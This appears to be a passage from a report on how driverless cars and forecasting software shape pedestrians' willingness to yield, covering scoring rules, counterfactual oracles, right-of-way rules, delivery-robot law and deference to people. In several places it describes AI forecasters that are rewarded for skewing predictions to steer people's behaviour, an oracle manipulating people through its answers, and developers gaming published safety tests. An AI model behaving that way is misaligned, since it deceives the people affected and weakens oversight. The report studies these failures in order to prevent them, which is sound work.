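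Engineers could also change how they score forecasts. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how the guarantee fails when the forecast does affect the outcome.

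Suppose that a forecast of 70% yielding would be exactly right, and that every 10 points added to the forecast raise yielding by 3 points. That forecast has an expected squared error of 0.210. A forecast of 85% raises yielding to 74.5% and has an expected squared error of 0.201, the lowest possible. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 10.5 points too high, and it makes more people wait.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some situation of this kind exists for every proper scoring rule that makes honesty the only best answer. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, engineers can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But such a rule penalizes the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it may forecast badly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes,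 such as waiting, walking and running, no rule can do this in general. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also constructs a simple class of rules for two outcomes that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

Another option is to use the pair of forecasts described earlier, one for a car that keeps going and one for a car that slows. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that such forecasts can always be correct if they affect people only through what the car does. Ordinary scoring still fails, because the forecaster can influence what the car does and therefore which forecast can be checked.

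For example, suppose that 90% of people yield if the car keeps going and 50% if it slows, and that the car keeps going only when the first forecast is above 95%. If an honest forecaster forecasts 90%, the car slows, and the expected squared error is 0.25 because half of the people yield and nobody can tell which half. If a forecaster forecasts 96% instead, the car keeps going, and the expected squared error is only 0.094. Training on squared error would therefore favour the false forecast, even though one person in ten would not yield to the car.

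Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. One ties the forecaster's score to the goals of whoever acts on the forecast, so that a forecast leading to a bad decision also scores badly. The other scores only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which removes the reward for making people more predictable. Engineers can't measure that gap from one pedestrian's choice, so they would need several comparable encounters for each forecast.

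### Learning only from forecasts that nobody used

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take a more drastic approach. They worried that a very capable oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, might use its answers to manipulate people. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If anyone reads the answer, the oracle receives no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which is why they call it a counterfactual oracle.

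In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, which are the ones people use.

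Ordinary retraining would remove that error by moving the forecast. In this example, the forecast would rise from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5, where it would be exactly right. By then it would also have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle avoids this drift by leaving the error uncorrected.

On a street, the car could slow down regardless of its forecast in a small random share of encounters, and engineers could train the software only on those encounters. In the earlier retraining example, the forecast would stay at 20%, the share of people who yield to a car that slows. The car would keep going a fifth of the time, and overall yielding would stop at 32% instead of rising to 50%.

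But slowing down in one encounter doesn't erase what people learned in the others. If they have formed a habit of waiting, they will bring it to the encounters used for training, and the forecast will still rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar problem with oracles. If one oracle's answer stays hidden but people ask a second one the same question, the first may predict a world that the second has influenced. Two companies whose cars share a street could have the same problem.

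*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides the answer only inside the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to withhold a real answer. The forecasts presumably depend, however, on how well that model represents a situation that never occurs.

### Drift without any incentive to steer

A forecaster can influence people even if it has nothing to gain from doing so. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, with readers deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability of a run that the forecast produced, a procedure that does not reward bank runs. A forecast that starts just below 60% falls to 10%, while one that starts just above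 60% climbs to 90%, at which point the bank probably fails.

The drift in the yielding example happened in the same way. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping wouldn't prevent it, because context swapping removes only the reward for causing a change.

Carroll and colleagues' simulation also shows this. The recommender that maximised only the next choice was not rewarded for changing anyone's preferences, but its users came to prefer items that would have engaged them far less under their old preferences.

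Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless see a safety advantage in such procedures, because the system doesn't choose among the possible end points to serve a goal of its own. This matters a great deal for a very capable system that might otherwise do so, but less for a pedestrian, who waits just as long whether or not the software had an incentive to make them wait.

### Yielding by rule

A more direct remedy is to stop the forecast from deciding who goes first. Wherever pedestrians have legal priority, the car would stop for anyone waiting to cross, even if its software forecast that they would stay put. A forecast could make the car more careful, for example when a child seems about to run into the road, but could not make it less careful. In the yielding example, the car would always slow, 20% of people would wait, and retraining would not raise that share. Outsiders could check whether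 cars follow the rule by standing at a kerb, much as Fowler did.

The rule delays cars more at busier crossings. Suppose people arrive independently and at random, and the car needs eight seconds in which nobody arrives. If one person arrives every ten seconds on average, the car waits about 4 seconds. At one person every two seconds, it waits about 100 seconds, and at one per second, about 50 minutes. The delay is short on quiet streets, but busy crossings would need traffic lights or some way of taking turns.

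Planners can also use traffic rules more flexibly to decide who has priority. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes one such planner, tested in simulation and on a full-size shuttle bus. It identifies the people and vehicles whose predicted paths conflict with its own, then gives each a number from −1 to 1 according to their right of way. Pedestrians and cyclists on or near the road generally get 1, and a car facing a red light gets −1. Where the rules give only relative priority, as at a yield sign, the numbers lie between −0.25 and 0.25. The planner uses these numbers in its assumptions about how the others will behave, then computes an equilibrium of the resulting game.

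These assumptions come from traffic rules, not from records of who usually gives way, so a habit of waiting wouldn't directly weaken a pedestrian's claim. But the first step still relies on a forecast. If the software predicts that someone standing at the kerb will stay there, their path doesn't conflict with the car's, and the planner could drop them before it considers their right of way. This might have happened to Fowler, who stood still after a single step. To prevent it, engineers would have to include everyone waiting at a crossing, whatever the software predicted.

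### Punishing people who take advantage

Cars that always give way may attract people who exploit them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), using an online game. A participant and a virtual driverless car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

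For 18 participants, the car followed the rule but backed off whenever they drove onto the bridge out of turn. For another 37, it also backed off, but retaliated in the next round by driving onto the bridge first and blocking it for about 18 seconds while sounding its horn, so the participant could earn no more than 2 cents.

About 15% of participants never pushed in. Of those who did, all 16 facing the forgiving car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 facing the retaliating car (p = 0.0016). Most of those 17 stopped after a few more attempts. Participants facing the retaliating car were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73% compared with 32%). One participant who faced the forgiving car said it "was completely submissive". The horn may have contributed to the effect, since only the retaliating car used it.

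To calculate the punishment, Cooper and colleagues capped what the participant could earn in a punishment round and then looked for the car's best strategy under that cap. Without the cap, the car's best strategy is to cross first every time, whoever has the right of way. The same calculation can therefore protect the car from bullying or lead it to bully others, depending on a limit that engineers choose.

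Retaliation would also be hard to carry over from a game to city traffic. The car has to meet the same driver again and recognise them, so a fleet would need to keep records of individuals. Blocking the bridge also delays the car's own passengers and anyone queuing behind. A car has few harmless ways to punish a pedestrian, who can walk around it.

### Can right of way resolve the dilemma?

Designers seem to have to choose between two kinds of harm. Sagheb and colleagues point out that people may drive aggressively around a car that always yields, and become more defensive around one that keeps merging in front of them. A threat can also affect the wrong people. In Sequential Chicken, for example, the threat that the vehicle keeps applies equally to pedestrians with and without legal priority.

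It would help if the car always yielded to people who have the right of way and held its place only against those who don't, while still braking to avoid a collision. People could then learn when to expect the car to stop, instead of learning to stay out of its way everywhere. Cooper and colleagues' car worked roughly this way, retaliating only against drivers who had gone out of turn.

This works best between two drivers at a bridge or a junction, where the rule is clear and either can wait safely. It works less well when the rule is vague, as in the argument over how much of a pedestrian has to be on the road before cars must stop. It also can't stop all exploitation, because a car that brakes for everyone has to give way to anyone prepared to walk in front of it. The best response may be to accept some exploitation, since losing a few seconds to a jaywalker does little harm compared with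 teaching everyone else to fear the car.

A more serious weakness is that the rule itself may be unfair. A car that strictly followed the Los Angeles traffic code of 1925 would have enforced pedestrians' recent loss of the street. Legislation can still take away the priority that people keep when software follows the law.

### Machines that defer to people

So far in this report, "deference" has meant people's habit of yielding to machines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, instead uses the word to mean an AI system leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when the system has better grounds for its own judgement. It compares this to a doctor who is sure that a patient needs an anaesthetic but must still ask for consent and accept a refusal.

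On a street, this would let people who want to cross overrule the car's forecast. If someone steps forward or raises a hand, the car stops, even if its software estimates that everyone would save time if the person waited. Pedestrians in Los Angeles in 1925 didn't trust drivers to respect a raised hand, but a fleet of self-driving cars could earn that trust by stopping every time.

*ARCHES* warns that too much deference can be catastrophic. If the system running a city's electricity grid obeyed one person's order to shut down, many people could suffer or die. A car that stopped for every raised hand would carry smaller risks of the same kind, since one person could trap a passenger or block an ambulance. Designers therefore have to decide whom the car should obey and which orders it should take from them. A pedestrian might be able to stop the car long enough to cross, while only police or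 emergency crews could hold it there or reroute it.

People's judgements also depend on how a machine presents its advice. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treats this influence as something to optimise. Its method learns from past records how people respond to different presentations, then decides whether to consult a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. Engineers can change how burdensome the method assumes consultation to be, without retraining the model.

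In a test on chest X-rays, the system could use the AI's diagnosis alone, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who had seen the AI's diagnosis. For one of the two conditions tested, it consulted a radiologist in 94% of cases when consultation was free. As the assumed cost of consultation rose, the share fell to 54%, then 8%, and finally zero. When consultation was free or cheap, diagnostic scores were somewhat better than with the best single policy applied to every case, and when it was expensive, they were the same.

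Gao and colleagues warn that their method could manipulate people's judgement or make them rely on AI too much. The method also assumes that people respond to each presentation in the same way over time, so it doesn't represent a radiologist who gradually gets used to agreeing with the AI. Something like Carroll and colleagues' penalty might help, by comparing the radiologist's answers with those they would have given without months of AI advice. The falling consultation rate is a separate problem. If a system's designers count people's involvement only as a burden, the system will stop consulting them once the burden is large enough.

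### What the law requires

American law already requires some machines to yield. According to Pittsburgh City Paper, most state laws on sidewalk delivery robots classify them as pedestrians, provided that they yield to human pedestrians and cyclists. The New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, a typical example, gives a robot a pedestrian's rights and duties but requires it to yield to people on the sidewalk or crosswalk and not "unreasonably interfere" with them.

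Classifying robots as pedestrians also gives them priority over other road users. A Wisconsin law says drivers at crossings without signals must yield to a delivery robot as they would to a person. Pennsylvania allows the robots to weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) and travel at 12 miles per hour on the sidewalk, so the duty to yield matters more there than it does for the 35-kilogram machines in Milton Keynes.

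Some texts leave room for argument about when robots must yield. A bill before the Louisiana Legislature requires robots to yield to other lawful traffic or not obstruct its right of way, but excuses them from pedestrians' duties that would "unreasonably burden" their operation. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* describes robots in Virginia as having the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians, which alone wouldn't settle who moves aside on a narrow pavement.

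Lawmakers were still working on these rules in 2026. The Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 986* would revise the section that requires operators to yield to people to include a reference to local ordinances. In April, a New York senator introduced *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026), which defines delivery devices as weighing up to 400 pounds without cargo.

Enforcement is the harder part. New Hampshire lets state and local police enforce traffic laws against the robots. According to the Wisconsin Legislature, a robot's operator in that state pays $2 to $20 for a first offence under some of the crossing rules, the same as a pedestrian. A company could easily treat fines that small as a running cost.

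Police also had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets them cite the manufacturer instead (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). The law makes the existing duty to stop for pedestrians easier to enforce, but an officer still has to notice the violation, which is unlikely if the pedestrian never leaves the kerb.

California has also adopted a rule to fine robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Anyone can check whether a company has broken this rule by timing how long its car blocks a crew. It is unclear whether any jurisdiction measures how often machines yield to people.

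Regulators could, for example, require cars to stop for at least 95% of the people waiting at crossings where pedestrians have priority. To measure this, they would have to count everyone near the kerb, not only those who step out, as in the audit described earlier. *ARCHES* warns that developers may learn to pass a published test without becoming safer, and recommends withholding some tests from them when the stakes are very high. A regulator could publish the 95% standard but keep secret which crossings it was filming.
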